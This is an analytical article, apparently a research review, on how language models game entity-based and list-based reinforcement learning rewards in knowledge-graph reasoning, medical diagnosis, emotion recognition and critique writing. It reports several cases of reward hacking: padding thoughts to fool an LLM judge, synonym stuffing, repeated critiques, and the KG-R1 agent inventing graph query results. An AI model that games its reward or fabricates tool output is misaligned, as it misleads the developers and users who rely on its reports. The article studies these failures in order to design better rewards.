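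The option-shuffling test has the same limitation. Kansal and Jha randomized the order of the wrong options to see whether the model relied on their position. The full method lost 1.17 points and the fine-tuned model lost 1.04. Both are robust to shuffling, so this can't be credited to the path reward. Shuffling also leaves the patient's description and the relevant entities unchanged, so a model that names those entities without using them can continue to do so.

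In one published trace, the model answers a five-hop question about a 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, whose oncologist wants to improve her nutrition and muscle mass. The model correctly chooses the option about birth defects from anabolic steroids. The trace mentions Ewing's sarcoma, pregnancy and oxandrolone (an anabolic steroid), which are on the ground-truth path, but omits brain neoplasms and hydroxycarbamide, which are also on it. Hydroxycarbamide is a cancer drug that appears nowhere in the question. Mentioning it would have raised the trace's coverage, even though it seems unlikely to add anything to the argument. The trace also includes the false claim that a 17-year-old is "not yet of childbearing age", which neither term of the reward penalizes.

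Stephen and Jha, who give their path reward only for correct answers, include a similar example from neuroscience. According to their commentary, the model follows a path from local interneurons through the cerebellum and sensorimotor transformations to voluntary movement. But the words "interneurons", "cerebellum" and "sensorimotor" don't appear in the printed trace. Its central claim, about adapting motor commands to "predicted sensory consequences", closely follows the wording of the correct option. Stephen and Jha leave to future work a systematic count of how often traces follow their paths.

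These are only two traces, and the researchers chose them as illustrations. In both, the model answered correctly but left out some of the path's entities, so neither looks like thorough entity stuffing. But they show that a correct answer, even from a model trained on path rewards, is poor evidence that the model reasoned along the path.

### Partial credit for wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues designed their reward, E-GRPO, for agents that search the web. The name stands for entity-aware GRPO. A correct response always earns 1, however many entities it names. A wrong response earns

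0.3 × (entities it matched / most entities matched by any response in the group)

and a response that breaks the required format or exceeds the length limits earns 0. The total number of entities behind the question cancels out of the formula. If a question has five and the best response in the group names one, that response earns the full 0.3 if its answer is wrong. If another response names all five, naming one earns only 0.06.

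For the invented patient, with cough, fever and pneumonia as the entities, the stuffed answer would earn at most 0.3, while any correct answer would earn 1. A wrong answer can never outscore a right one. Naming extra entities can raise the reward only if the answer is wrong, although an agent doesn't know in advance whether it will be.

Within that range, the incentive can still be strong. The agents wrote eight responses to each question. If all eight are wrong and only one names a relevant entity, that response gets an advantage of about 2.65, the same as a correct response would get among seven wrong ones under an answer-only reward.

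The weight of 0.3 cancels out in such a group, but it matters when a group contains a correct response. An example is a group with one correct response, one wrong response that earns the full bonus, and six wrong responses that earn none of it.

| Weight of the entity bonus | Advantage of the wrong response that names the entity |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GRPO) | −0.38 |
| 0.3 | +0.41 |
| 0.5 | +0.90 |

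At a weight of 0.3, training already makes this wrong response more probable, even though the group contains a correct one. At 0.5 the effect is more than twice as strong. This may help explain why, when Zhao and colleagues varied the weight, accuracy on four difficult web-research benchmarks improved as the weight rose to 0.3, then fell on most of them at 0.5. They attribute the drop to the larger bonus distracting the model from getting the final answer right. Reducing the weight from 0.3 to zero over the first 60 of 80 training steps made no consistent difference.

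At a weight of 0.3, the reward improved the agents. The 7-billion-parameter version beat its ordinary GRPO counterpart by 0.6 to 3.9 points on the four benchmarks, and the 30-billion-parameter version beat its counterpart by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Both comparisons isolate the entity bonus, unlike Kansal and Jha's comparison for their larger model. The 30-billion-parameter version also used fewer searches and page visits than its counterpart, so it was not simply browsing more to collect names.

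The case for the reward is based on the eight-attempt comparison described earlier, in which correct attempts usually named more of the relevant entities than failed ones. Zhao and colleagues also found that most correct responses matched as many entities as the best response in their group. Many wrong responses matched none, and the rest were spread over the middle and upper range. The bonus is meant for wrong responses that matched some entities, which Zhao and colleagues call near-misses.

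### What it takes to match an entity

Stuffing is harder in web search than in the medical case because the questions describe their entities without naming them. One example asks for a naval officer who led a polar expedition on a ship named after an Austrian admiral, later proposed an international scientific initiative, and received a high honour from a British geographical society. The entities to match are the *Tegetthoff*, the International Polar Year and the Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal. Repeating the question earns no reward, so an agent has to find these names in its searches or already know them.

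Zhao and colleagues count only names in the agent's thoughts, the passages it writes between searches. When they also counted names in search results and web pages, many more wrong responses had high match rates. Often a search had returned the key entity and the agent had ignored it. Counting only the thoughts avoids giving credit for entities that appear only in retrieved text, but the agent can still get credit for naming an entity without having established anything about it.

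For example, an agent trained without the entity bonus gets the polar question wrong, settling on Julius von Payer, the expedition's other leader. Along the way it plans to look for honours "such as the Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal or Patron's Medal". Exact string matching counts this as a mention of the Founder's Medal, although the agent has only listed it as one of two possibilities. The response also mentions *Tegetthoff*, so it matches two of the three entities. E-GRPO would give this response a reward of 0.2 if another response in the group matched all three, and 0.3 if none matched more than two.

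The agent trained with the bonus gives the right answer, Karl Weyprecht. It too names the medal early, and by its fourth thought it has written all three names while still planning to check whether Weyprecht received the medal. Good researchers write down hypotheses before testing them, so neither passage is suspicious. But an agent in training could earn the same credit by writing down likely names without ever checking them. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many matches in their runs came from unchecked names.

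Zhao and colleagues observed one form of padding in a trained agent. In preliminary experiments, they used a language model to judge whether the agent's thoughts mentioned an entity. The agent learned to lengthen its thoughts with phrases that sounded relevant but did not contain the correct entities, and the language model wrongly gave it partial credit. The researchers give no figures for how quickly the agent learned to do this or how much reward it gained.

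They responded by switching to exact string matching, which is also much faster. Vague phrases no longer earn credit because the full name has to appear, but a thought that contains the exact name still does, whatever the agent says about that entity.

To catch legitimate variations such as abbreviations, Zhao and colleagues later had a language model write 5 to 10 variants of each entity's name and searched the agent's thoughts for any of them. The language model sees only the entity, so the agent's text can't influence which variants earn credit. With the variants, the match rate separated correct from incorrect responses more clearly than before. Training with them raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points on three of the four benchmarks and left the fourth unchanged.

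## Rewards for entities that lie close to the question in the graph

A reward based on graph proximity scores an entity by how easily a walk along the graph's links reaches it from the entities in the question. It requires only the question and the graph, whereas a coverage reward also requires the ground-truth path for each training question. Yan and colleagues use a proximity reward for diagnosis in RLKGF (reinforcement learning from knowledge graph feedback). Their reward never compares the model's answer with the correct diagnosis, so training favours the wrong disease when that disease is easier to reach in the graph.

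### How the graph scores a diagnosis

RLKGF works in five steps.

1. A program finds the patient's symptoms in the graph. It collects every disease that causes at least one of them, and the other symptoms of those diseases. These entities and their links form the patient's subgraph.
2. The program runs a random walk with restart from each symptom. At each step, an imaginary walker either follows a random link or jumps back to the starting symptom. The more often the walker ends up at a disease, the higher that disease scores.
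3. A small graph neural network provides a second score. It describes each entity by a list of numbers and mixes each list with those of the entity's neighbours, twice. The program then measures how similar each disease's numbers are to each symptom's.
4. A function called a softmax turns each set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 across the candidate diseases. The reward for naming a disease is a weighted average of its two scores.
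5. The reward trains the language model through proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and reinforces responses that earn more than the critic predicted.

The walk in the second step follows the formula

*w*′ = *c* × *Aw* + (1 − *c*) × *e*

Here *w* lists the walker's probability of being at each entity, and *w*′ is the same list one step later. Multiplying by *A* divides each entity's probability among its neighbours. The list *e* has a 1 for the starting symptom and a 0 for every other entity. The program repeats the step until the probabilities stop changing.

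Yan and colleagues set *c* to 0.7, so the walker restarts 30% of the time. The restarts keep the score tied to the question. *Prioritization of oligogenic variant combinations in whole exomes* (2024), which uses the same algorithm, explains that the more often the walker restarts, the closer it stays to its starting point.

The neural network's score has a small weight, so the walk determines most of the reward. But removing either score lowered the trained models' accuracy by about the same amount, between 1.5 and 2.7 percentage points on average. The two scores probably overlap a good deal, since both are computed from the same links.

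### The wrong disease wins

In the invented graph, a walker that takes one step from each of the patient's three symptoms reaches the diseases with these probabilities:

| Starting symptom | Rhinitis | Pneumonia | Enteritis | Asthma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Fever | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Nasal congestion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.444 | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.111 |

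The patient has pneumonia, but rhinitis scores much higher. Averaging over the symptoms is an assumption, because the published formulas don't specify how to combine them. The example also leaves out the softmax and the neural network. Running the walk to the end with *c* = 0.7 changes the scores only a little. The resulting scores, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.406 for rhinitis, 0.297 for pneumonia, 0.161 for enteritis and 0.136 for asthma.

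Rhinitis wins because nasal congestion has only one link and so passes on its whole probability, while cough divides its probability among three diseases. This is often sensible, since a symptom with a single known cause is a strong clue. But the program can't distinguish a symptom that really has one cause from a symptom whose other causes are missing from the graph.

If the graph also contained the triple "pneumonia causes nasal congestion", half of nasal congestion's probability would go to each disease. The two averages would swap, with pneumonia at 0.444 and rhinitis at 0.278, so a single missing triple changes which diagnosis the reward favours.

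Of the four responses to this patient, the stuffed answer and the hedged enumeration both settle on rhinitis and would each earn 0.444, while the reasoned answer would earn 0.278. A model would learn to give the wrong diagnosis simply by being trained on this reward.

### What a list would earn

RLKGF defines a score for one disease at a time. A developer who applied it to responses that name several diseases would have to choose a rule for combining the scores.

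| Rule | Pneumonia alone | Rhinitis alone | Pneumonia and rhinitis | All four diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.278 | 0.444 | 0.722 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.278 | 0.444 | 0.361 | 0.25 |
| Maximum | 0.278 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 |

If the scores are summed, every extra name raises the reward, and listing all the candidates earns the highest possible reward for any patient. If only the maximum score counts, the full list earns as much as the best single answer, so the model can get that reward without identifying the best answer. Averaging removes the incentive to list every candidate, but adding rhinitis to a correct answer of pneumonia still raises the reward from 0.278 to 0.361.

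Yan and colleagues avoided this choice. Their prompt gives the model a fixed list of diseases and tells it to return exactly one, or to reply that it doesn't know. It also forbids explanations, so there is no reasoning trace to fill with nearby entities. This defence is simple and probably effective, but it doesn't show how the reward would behave if a model could write freely.

### How far the reward can take a model

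A model that learned to maximize this reward perfectly would always name the disease with the highest score, so its accuracy would equal that of the graph's top choice. Yan and colleagues measured the accuracy of that top choice on four sets of Chinese patient cases. The last column gives their best result from a model trained on the reward. For all four sets, that model was Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model.

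| Dataset | Diseases | Graph's top choice correct | Best trained model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MZ | 4 | 68.5% | 62.7% |
| DXY | 5 | 82.5% | 73.1% |
| GMD | 12 | 79.1% | 71.1% |
| MED-D | 20 | 80.5% | 38.0% |

Training improved the models a lot, but they all remained below this ceiling, so they still had room to improve under this reward. On DXY, for example, the same model had scored 45.3% before training. If a stronger model diagnosed these patients better than the graph does, the reward would favour a wrong answer in 17% to 32% of cases, and training would tend to make the model worse.

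The gap on MED-D is much larger than the others. Yan and colleagues observe that the scores move closer together as the number of candidate diseases grows. Because the scores add up to 1, the average falls from 0.25 with four candidates to 0.05 with twenty, so naming the best disease instead of a mediocre one makes little difference to the reward. Under a summing rule, having more candidates would also increase the advantage of listing many diseases over naming one, since the full list would still earn 1.

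Narrow gaps may not be the main problem on MED-D. Its patients have 17.6 symptoms on average, compared with about five in the other datasets, and the same model reached only 48.2% with ordinary supervised training. GRPO would widen the gaps by dividing by the standard deviation, but it would also widen them where the graph ranks the wrong disease higher.

The ceiling also depends on how complete the graph is. For DXY, Yan and colleagues repeated the test with a separately built Chinese medical graph, which contained only 53% of the dataset's links between diseases and symptoms. Diagnostic accuracy with this graph was 52.4%. They compare this with the results from the complete graph but don't make clear whether the 52.4% is for the graph's top choice or a trained model.

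| Disease | Share of its links in the graph | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Upper respiratory infection | 78% | 74% |
| Allergic rhinitis | 63% | 89% |
| Pneumonia | 55% | 29% |
| Hand, foot and mouth disease | 41% | 55% |
| Childhood diarrhoea | 33% | 25% |

Diseases with more of their links present generally did better, but pneumonia did worse than hand, foot and mouth disease despite having more of its links present. This is possibly because pneumonia competes with the two respiratory diseases above it in the table, which share symptoms such as cough and fever with it and had even more of their links present.

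A published error involves the same two diseases as the invented example. A patient in GMD had a cough, a blocked and runny nose, throat discomfort and fever. The expert diagnosed pneumonia, but the trained model output rhinitis. Yan and colleagues attribute the error to the many diseases that share these symptoms.

The graph may not have caused the error in this case. The researchers print an abridged list of its links, in which pneumonia connects to all five symptoms and rhinitis to all but fever. One step of the walk over those links gives pneumonia 0.254 and rhinitis 0.225. Unless the omitted links change the order, the walk gave the right disease a slightly higher score, and the model failed to learn that difference. The gap of about 0.03 also shows how weak the training signal can be.

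### Entities with many links

A disease with many links in the graph is easy to reach from almost any set of symptoms. The restart limits this advantage but doesn't remove it. Without restarts, a walker in the long run visits each entity in proportion to its number of links, wherever it started. In the invented graph, rhinitis and pneumonia have two links each, so they would tie whatever the patient's symptoms. A model could exploit the remaining advantage by ignoring the symptoms and naming a well-connected disease for every patient, which on average would earn more than a random guess.

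Biologists have encountered the same bias when using random walks to find disease genes. *DADA* (2011) tested the method by ranking the protein known to be involved in a disease against 99 others from the same region of the genome. The method worked well for highly connected proteins but poorly for those with fewer than six known links, and many disease genes are poorly connected.

Scores from embedding models have a similar problem. These models represent entities as lists of numbers, as does the third step of RLKGF. *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2021) examined Hetionet, a large graph of diseases, genes and drugs. A model used to predict which genes are associated with a disease gave higher scores to genes with more links. It sometimes scored a well-connected gene above one whose association with the disease had been in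 its training data. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) summarizes these experiments and reports that the bias toward well-connected genes appeared for all 137 diseases tested.

An entity can have many links because it matters or because scientists have studied it a lot. *The probability of edge existence due to node degree* (2024) attributes the uneven number of links in biomedical networks to both. Preferring well-connected entities is not always a mistake. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* (2026) points out that proteins such as p53 are central to how cells survive. In diagnosis, too, a disease with many recorded symptoms may be common, and a common disease is often the right answer.

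The same review describes a way to separate the two cases by rewiring the graph at random while keeping each entity's number of links the same. If the scores predict the right answers almost as well on the rewired graph, they depended on the number of links and not on what the links connect. *The Role of Graph Topology in the Performance of Biomedical Knowledge Graph* (2024) measures this more directly by checking whether the entities that a model wrongly puts among its top 100 guesses tend to have many incoming links.

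These studies tested algorithms that rank entities, and none trained a language model on the resulting scores. Yan and colleagues don't report whether their models overused the best-connected diseases. The bias in the scores is well documented, but it is still only a prediction that a language model would exploit it.

### Paths that reach the right answer through the wrong relations

A random walk counts every route to an entity, including routes irrelevant to the question. RLKGF partly avoids this problem because its graph contains only one relation, "causes". In a general graph with hundreds of relations, many routes connect a question to its answer by accident.

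In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping*, Lin, Socher and Xiong (2018) trained a program to answer a query by moving from one entity to the next through a graph. It earned a reward of 1 if it stopped at the right entity. In their example graph, the query is where Barack Obama was born. The program can go from Obama to John McCain through an endorsement, then to the United States, where McCain lives, and then to Hawaii, which is in the United States. They call this kind of route a spurious path, because it ends at the right answer but gives no reason to think that Obama was born there.

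The reward is the same for this path as for a valid one. Spurious paths usually outnumber valid ones, so the program tends to find them first, and training then makes it more likely to take them again. According to Lin and colleagues, entities with many links make the problem worse because they create more spurious paths.

Their fix, action dropout, hides a random selection of links at each training step, which forces the program to try other paths. Without it, a score for how highly the program ranked the right answer fell on all five graphs tested, by 2.7 to 11.7 points out of 100. The researchers didn't count spurious paths directly, so some of the benefit may have come from wider exploration.

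Lin and colleagues also gave partial credit for answers that the graph didn't list as correct, since the graph might be incomplete. An embedding model estimated how plausible each of these answers was. This helped on most of the graphs, but given the results from Hetionet, it may also have given some of the partial credit to well-connected entities.

In *Reward on Path*, Gao, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured how poorly a correct destination identifies a correct path. In one of their examples, the question calls for the path "sibling, then nationality", but the path "nationality" alone leads to the same answer because the person and the sibling are from the same country.

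The researchers used two sets of questions about Freebase, a large general-purpose graph. WebQSP has fairly simple questions, while those in CWQ combine several conditions. The researchers sampled 200 training questions with more than one path to the answer from each set, and checked how often each scoring method ranked the human-annotated path first.

| Scoring method | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
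| How well the path's end points match the correct answers | 71.3% | 22.2% |
| Similarity between the wording of the question and the path | 56.9% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 56.5% |
| Learned path reward | 90.2% | 71.8% |

On the harder questions, the first method chose the wrong path more than three quarters of the time, even though it had access to the correct answers. A reward based only on whether a path ends at the right entity would often reinforce wrong reasoning on such questions.

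A small network computes the learned reward from the question and the relations on the path. During training, the network has to find at least some support for the answer among the paths that reach it, but it can vary how much each path contributes. Each path that also leads to wrong entities adds a separate penalty. Across many questions, the network can learn that "nationality" alone is a poor match for a question about a sibling.

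The learned reward also helped in training. Gao and colleagues used it to train a language model that writes paths, and a second model answered the questions from what those paths retrieved. The answers had an F1 score of 81.9 on WebQSP and 62.8 on CWQ. When the final stage of training instead rewarded every path that reached an answer, the scores were 80.6 and 61.0. Removing the learned reward from both stages lowered the scores to 77.8 and 59.5. The differences are small given how much better the learned reward was at picking the right path, presumably because a wrong path that reaches the right answer still helps the second model answer correctly.

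### Judging paths and making diagnoses

A language model could also judge paths. In *Brittleness and Promise*, Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to decide which paths in the Unified Medical Language System support a patient's diagnosis. They took medical concepts from hospital notes and followed links up to two hops from each one. They counted any path that ended at the patient's diagnosis as valid without checking whether the relations along it made medical sense, so the labels include spurious paths.

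The models could learn this task well. In one test, a model had to pick the single valid path out of ten and was scored on the word overlap between its answer and the correct one. Supervised training followed by GRPO raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 19.3 to 85.0 out of 100.

The skill carried over poorly to diagnosis. When the same model wrote the patient's diagnoses from the notes, its overlap score was 13.0, down from 21.1 before any training. Two weaker path judges based on the same model scored about 21.7. On multiple-choice medical questions, however, the best path-trained version of each model scored 1.2 to 12.8 points higher than its untrained version.

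Word overlap is a crude measure of a diagnosis. Khatwani and colleagues mention a model that got no credit for writing "hyperkalemia" where the graph has the synonym "K excess". But the drop from 21.1 to 13.0 is large, and it occurred in the model that had become best at judging paths. A model can evidently learn to match the graph's path labels without learning to diagnose. The researchers didn't use these judges to reward another model, so how easily a model could fool them is unknown.

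### A model that invented its own graph results

In the clearest published case of a model gaming a graph-based reward, the model made up the results of its graph queries. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes KG-R1, an agent that answers questions by querying a server that holds the graph. The server returns entities or relations, and the agent can query it again before answering.

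KG-R1's reward has several parts. One part rewards a correct answer. Another gives 1 if any correct answer appears anywhere in the retrieved information, and subtracts nothing for wrong entities. Smaller rewards at each turn are for well-formed queries that return something useful. The standard version uses GRPO, but the developers also tried PPO and observed reward hacking with it.

In one example, the agent is asked who directed the film *Inception*. Normally, the agent sends a query and the server returns Christopher Nolan. The agent trained with PPO wrote the query and then made up the server's reply, which listed Christopher Nolan, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan. It gave as its final answer that Nolan had directed the film with the other four as co-directors.

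This is a shotgun list where the evidence was supposed to be. The developers say that the agent fabricated results to earn reward, and that the critic couldn't distinguish them from real ones. They don't say which part of the reward the fabrication earned. If the scoring program treated the invented reply as retrieved information, one correct name would earn the full retrieval reward.

The four extra names don't help the agent on this question, since Nolan alone would have been enough, but they might help on others. An agent that adds the same famous people to every reply will sometimes include the right one by luck, and famous people are also likely to be among the best-connected entities in a general graph. The developers give only this one example and don't report how often the agent fabricated results.

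PPO alone may not explain the fall in accuracy, because the PPO run also left out the rewards at each turn. The developers separately tested GRPO without those rewards.

| Training | Correct on WebQSP | Correct on CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with all rewards | 82.8% | 65.3% |
| GRPO without turn rewards | 69.3% | 52.0% |
| PPO without turn rewards | 59.6% | 35.7% |

Leaving out the turn rewards accounts for more than half of the drop on WebQSP and a little under half on CWQ. The rest of the drop came with the switch to PPO. The fabrication may have contributed to that part, or it may be another result of a training run that went badly.

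The version trained with GRPO queried the real server in its published examples, but some of its answers were still lists. When asked for the film that Mike Jefferies wrote and Nick Cannon starred in, it gave four titles, one of them correct. When asked for a video game published by Softdisk, it gave twelve names. Seven were games on the reference list, and the other five included a school and a film company.

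## Lists of candidate answers

A model that isn't sure of an answer can give several, as KG-R1 did when it gave twelve names after being asked for one video game. Whether this increases the reward depends on how the reward function scores the wrong entries.

### When a longer list pays

Suppose a model gives the invented patient a 40% chance of having rhinitis, 35% for pneumonia, 15% for asthma and 10% for enteritis. Exactly one of these is correct, and the model lists diseases from the most to the least likely. Here are three ways to score its list:

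- Any match pays 1 if the correct disease appears anywhere on the list.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A list of *k* diseases that includes the correct one has a precision of 1/*k* and a recall of 1, so it earns 2/(*k* + 1).
- Reciprocal rank pays 1 divided by the position of the correct disease, so second place earns 0.5.

A list without the correct disease earns 0 under all of them. The average rewards are as follows.

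| Diseases listed | Any match | F1 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhinitis | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rhinitis, pneumonia | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| Rhinitis, pneumonia, asthma | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.625 |
| All four | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

If any match earns the full reward of 1, a model can list all four diseases and get it whatever the patient has, without any medical knowledge. Once every response in a GRPO group lists all four, they all get the same reward and learning stops.

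With F1, the best list has two diseases. Adding an entry raises the expected F1 only if the entry's probability is more than half of the current expected F1. Rhinitis alone has an expected F1 of 0.40, so a second disease needs a probability above 0.20, and pneumonia's is high enough. The pair has an expected F1 of 0.50, so a third disease needs a probability above 0.25, and asthma's is too low.

Longer lists can therefore score higher under F1 when the model is less certain. If the model gave all four diseases equal probability, listing all of them would earn 0.40 on average, compared with 0.25 for a single guess. A model that has learned nothing about the patient still does best by listing every candidate disease.

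Adding entries to the list never lowers the reciprocal rank, although each new entry adds less than the one before. The metric does reward the model for putting the most likely diseases first, since the full list in reverse order would earn only 0.39.

The same arithmetic applies to a reasoning trace. Suppose the path consists of cough, fever and the correct disease, and the model copies the two symptoms from the question. If it also names rhinitis, its expected coverage is 0.80, which rises to 0.92, 0.97 and 1.00 as it adds the other diseases. Scoring the same entities by F1 gives 0.80, 0.79, 0.73 and 0.67, so every disease after the first lowers the reward. Because the two symptoms are certain to match, adding another disease now raises expected F1 only if its probability is above 0.40, and pneumonia's no longer is. Scoring by F1 would stop a model from listing every disease in its trace,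 but it would also discourage it from considering pneumonia, which is what the patient has.

### A model that named too many emotions

F1 penalizes wrong entries only if the scoring program counts them. The model in *AffectGPT-RL*, which names the emotions of speakers in short video clips, padded its answers with synonyms even though its reward was an F1 score. In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had observed the same padding in an earlier version of the model.

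The flaw is in how the program processes words before it computes F1. It first reduces words to a base form, so "happier" becomes "happy". It then merges synonyms, so "joyful" also becomes "happy". Finally, it replaces each word with its broader group on an emotion wheel, a chart that groups specific emotions under broader ones. It computes precision and recall on the resulting groups and averages the F1 scores from five wheels.

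Suppose the true labels are "happy" and "surprised", and the model answers "happy, joyful, cheerful, glad, delighted, surprised, amazed, astonished". If the program merges these eight words into the two correct groups, the answer has perfect precision and earns an F1 of 1. If the program counts each word separately, only two of the eight match, and the answer earns an F1 of 0.4.

A word from a wrong group still lowers precision, so the model can't just list every emotion. But an extra near-synonym might even raise the score, because not all the wheels group words the same way, and it may match on a wheel where the first word did not.

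Lian and colleagues had also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, because it was limiting performance. This removed one limit that might have slowed the habit.

The developers tried three penalties. Each multiplies the reward by a factor below 1 when the model gives more words (*n*) than there are true labels (*m*). The table shows the factor for two labels and eight words, and the trained models' scores on a test set of 532 clips, measured with the same F1 metric, out of 100.

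| Factor | Two labels, eight words | *AffectGPT-R1* | *AffectGPT-RL*, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / (*n* − *m* + 1) | 0.14 | 67.44 | 67.74 |
| *m* / *n* | 0.25 | 67.79 | 68.05 |
| log *m* / log *n* | 0.33 | 68.05 | 68.00 |
| No penalty | 1 | 68.39 | not reported |

Both papers report that all three penalties ended the overlong answers, but neither gives word counts from before and after. The strictest penalty also caused "reward degradation", so both papers prefer the other two.

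The model trained without a penalty has the highest score, but it leads by less than a point on a metric it had learned to raise by padding its answers, which is weak evidence that it recognizes emotions better. Padding can't explain most of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The earlier AffectGPT model, trained without reinforcement learning, scored 62.52, and about 94% of the gain over that score remained under the logarithmic penalty.

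If a clip has only one true label, the formula for that penalty, as printed, gives no reward to any answer with two or more words, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. So although this penalty is the mildest for clips with several labels, it is the harshest for clips with one.

*AffectGPT-RL* may still list more emotions than it needs to. On four tests where the model only has to judge whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative, it scored 0.2 to 1.9 points below the version without reinforcement learning. Its developers attribute this partly to the model naming several subtle emotions when a simple label would have been enough. The version they tested was probably trained with the logarithmic penalty, because its emotion score, 68.05, is the same as that of a single run with that penalty.

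### A critic that repeated itself

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, encountered over-listing when they used recall, and then a different kind of padding when they used F1. They were training a model to critique two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. With only two choices, a model can easily be right for bad reasons. Across several existing models, they found that 20% to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques.

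They therefore added a reward for critiques that matched human ones, using another language model to find the matches. Their first version measured recall, the share of the human critiques that the model had also made. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark performance fell.

Recall had looked like a good choice beforehand. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and checked which automatic score best matched their labels. With the strongest judge and all the human critiques, recall matched the labels 94% of the time and F1 86%. When the judge considered only the core arguments, both matched 92% of the time. But the critiques in this check came from a model that had no incentive to inflate its recall.

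Wang and colleagues then switched to F1 on the core arguments. A response earned the extra reward only if it chose the right answer and its F1 was above 0.5. This improved accuracy in runs of 150 steps. In much longer runs, which also used a learned predictor of the critique reward, the model began to repeat the same critiques. Its responses became extremely long, and the critique reward kept rising while the reward for correct choices fell.

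They don't explain how repetition raised the score, but perhaps the judge counted each copy as another match. Suppose a person made one core critique and the model made four, one of which matches. The model's precision is 1/4 and its F1 is 0.4, which is too low for the reward. If the model repeats the matching critique and the judge counts both copies, precision becomes 2/5 and F1 rises to 0.57, which is enough to earn the reward.

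To fix this, they told the judge to check for repeated arguments before computing the similarity. They give no figures for how well this worked.

The emotion metric and the critique judge seem to have had opposite flaws. The emotion metric merged similar words, so adding more of them carried no penalty. If the explanation above is right, the judge did not merge identical critiques, so repeating one raised the score. A safer rule would let each correct item match only one entry in the response and count every other entry as an error.

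### Rewards for lists of diagnoses

In medicine, a list can be the right answer. Doctors often begin with a differential diagnosis, a ranked set of possible causes, and then order tests to narrow it down. A model that named only rhinitis for the invented patient would leave out pneumonia, which is usually more dangerous and to which the model assigns only a slightly lower probability. Developers of diagnostic models therefore want to allow lists without rewarding indiscriminate ones, and four reward designs from 2026 take different approaches to this.

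In *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a model interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and gives one or more diagnoses. Language models judge how well each diagnosis fits each true condition, with help from standard disease vocabularies. A full match counts as 1 and weaker matches count as less. Matching is one-to-one, so if a patient has only pneumonia and the model answers "pneumonia, bacterial pneumonia, lung infection", only one of the three diagnoses can match.

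The score is then

score = *s* / (*αn* + *βm*)

where *s* is the total value of the matches, *n* the number of diagnoses given and *m* the number of true conditions. The weights *α* and *β* add up to 1. When both are 0.5, the score is F1. A larger *α* charges more for extra diagnoses, and a larger *β* charges more for missed ones. For the invented patient, the best list has three diseases if *α* is 0.2, two if it is 0.5 and one if it is 0.9. The choice of *α* is therefore a medical judgement about how a missed disease compares with a false suspicion.

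Zhan and colleagues use the same matching for training and testing, but their headline accuracy counts a case as correct if every true condition has a good enough match, no matter how many other diagnoses the model names. Their precision figures help show whether the model exploited this.

| 8-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.3% | 13.7% | 15.3% |
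| After supervised training | 24.7% | 19.0% | 22.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37.1% | 31.8% | 34.6% |

Reinforcement learning raised precision by about two thirds and recall by half. If the model had learned to list more diseases, precision should have risen less than recall, so this is fairly good evidence that the gain in accuracy did not come from longer lists.

#### A reward that divides credit across the list

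Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, designed a reward that depends on both the position of the correct diagnosis and the length of the list. Their model reads a pathology case and proposes diagnoses and further tests. In a later stage, it sees test results and diagnoses the case again. If the correct diagnosis is in position *i* on a list of *n*, the reward is

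*e*^(−*i*/*τ*) / (*e*^(−1/*τ*) + *e*^(−2/*τ*) + … + *e*^(−*n*/*τ*))

The formula divides a total credit of 1 among all positions on the list, with larger shares near the top. Lengthening the list splits the same credit among more positions. The parameter *τ* controls how even the shares are. When *τ* is low, the top few positions get nearly all the credit, so adding entries reduces their shares only slightly.

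Because the shares add up to 1, the expected reward is a weighted average of the probabilities of the listed diseases. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so naming only the most likely disease gives an expected reward at least as high as any list does. The expected rewards below are for the invented patient and use the two values of *τ* that Hua and colleagues chose.

| Diseases listed | *τ* = 0.8 | *τ* = 1.5 |
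|---|---|---|
| One | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Two | 0.389 | 0.383 |
| Three | 0.375 | 0.348 |
| Four | 0.370 | 0.331 |

Listing extra candidates lowers the expected reward only slightly, especially at 0.8. Adding six useless entries to the list of four would lower it by less than 1% at 0.8 and by about 7% at 1.5. The researchers use 0.8 when the model has only the initial information, so that it can consider many possibilities, and 1.5 once it has test results and should commit.

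They compared this changing *τ* with fixed values and with an ordinary reward of 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. They describe the ordinary reward as the limit of their formula as *τ* approaches 0, but in that limit the formula rewards only a correct diagnosis in first place. The tests covered 386 cases.

| Reward | Average length of first list | Correct diagnosis on first list | Correct diagnosis ranked first after test results |
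|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a hit, 0 otherwise | 9.56 | 62.4% | 31.4% |
| *τ* = 0.8 throughout | 8.66 | 65.2% | 32.5% |
| *τ* = 1.5 throughout | 7.25 | 57.2% | 31.6% |
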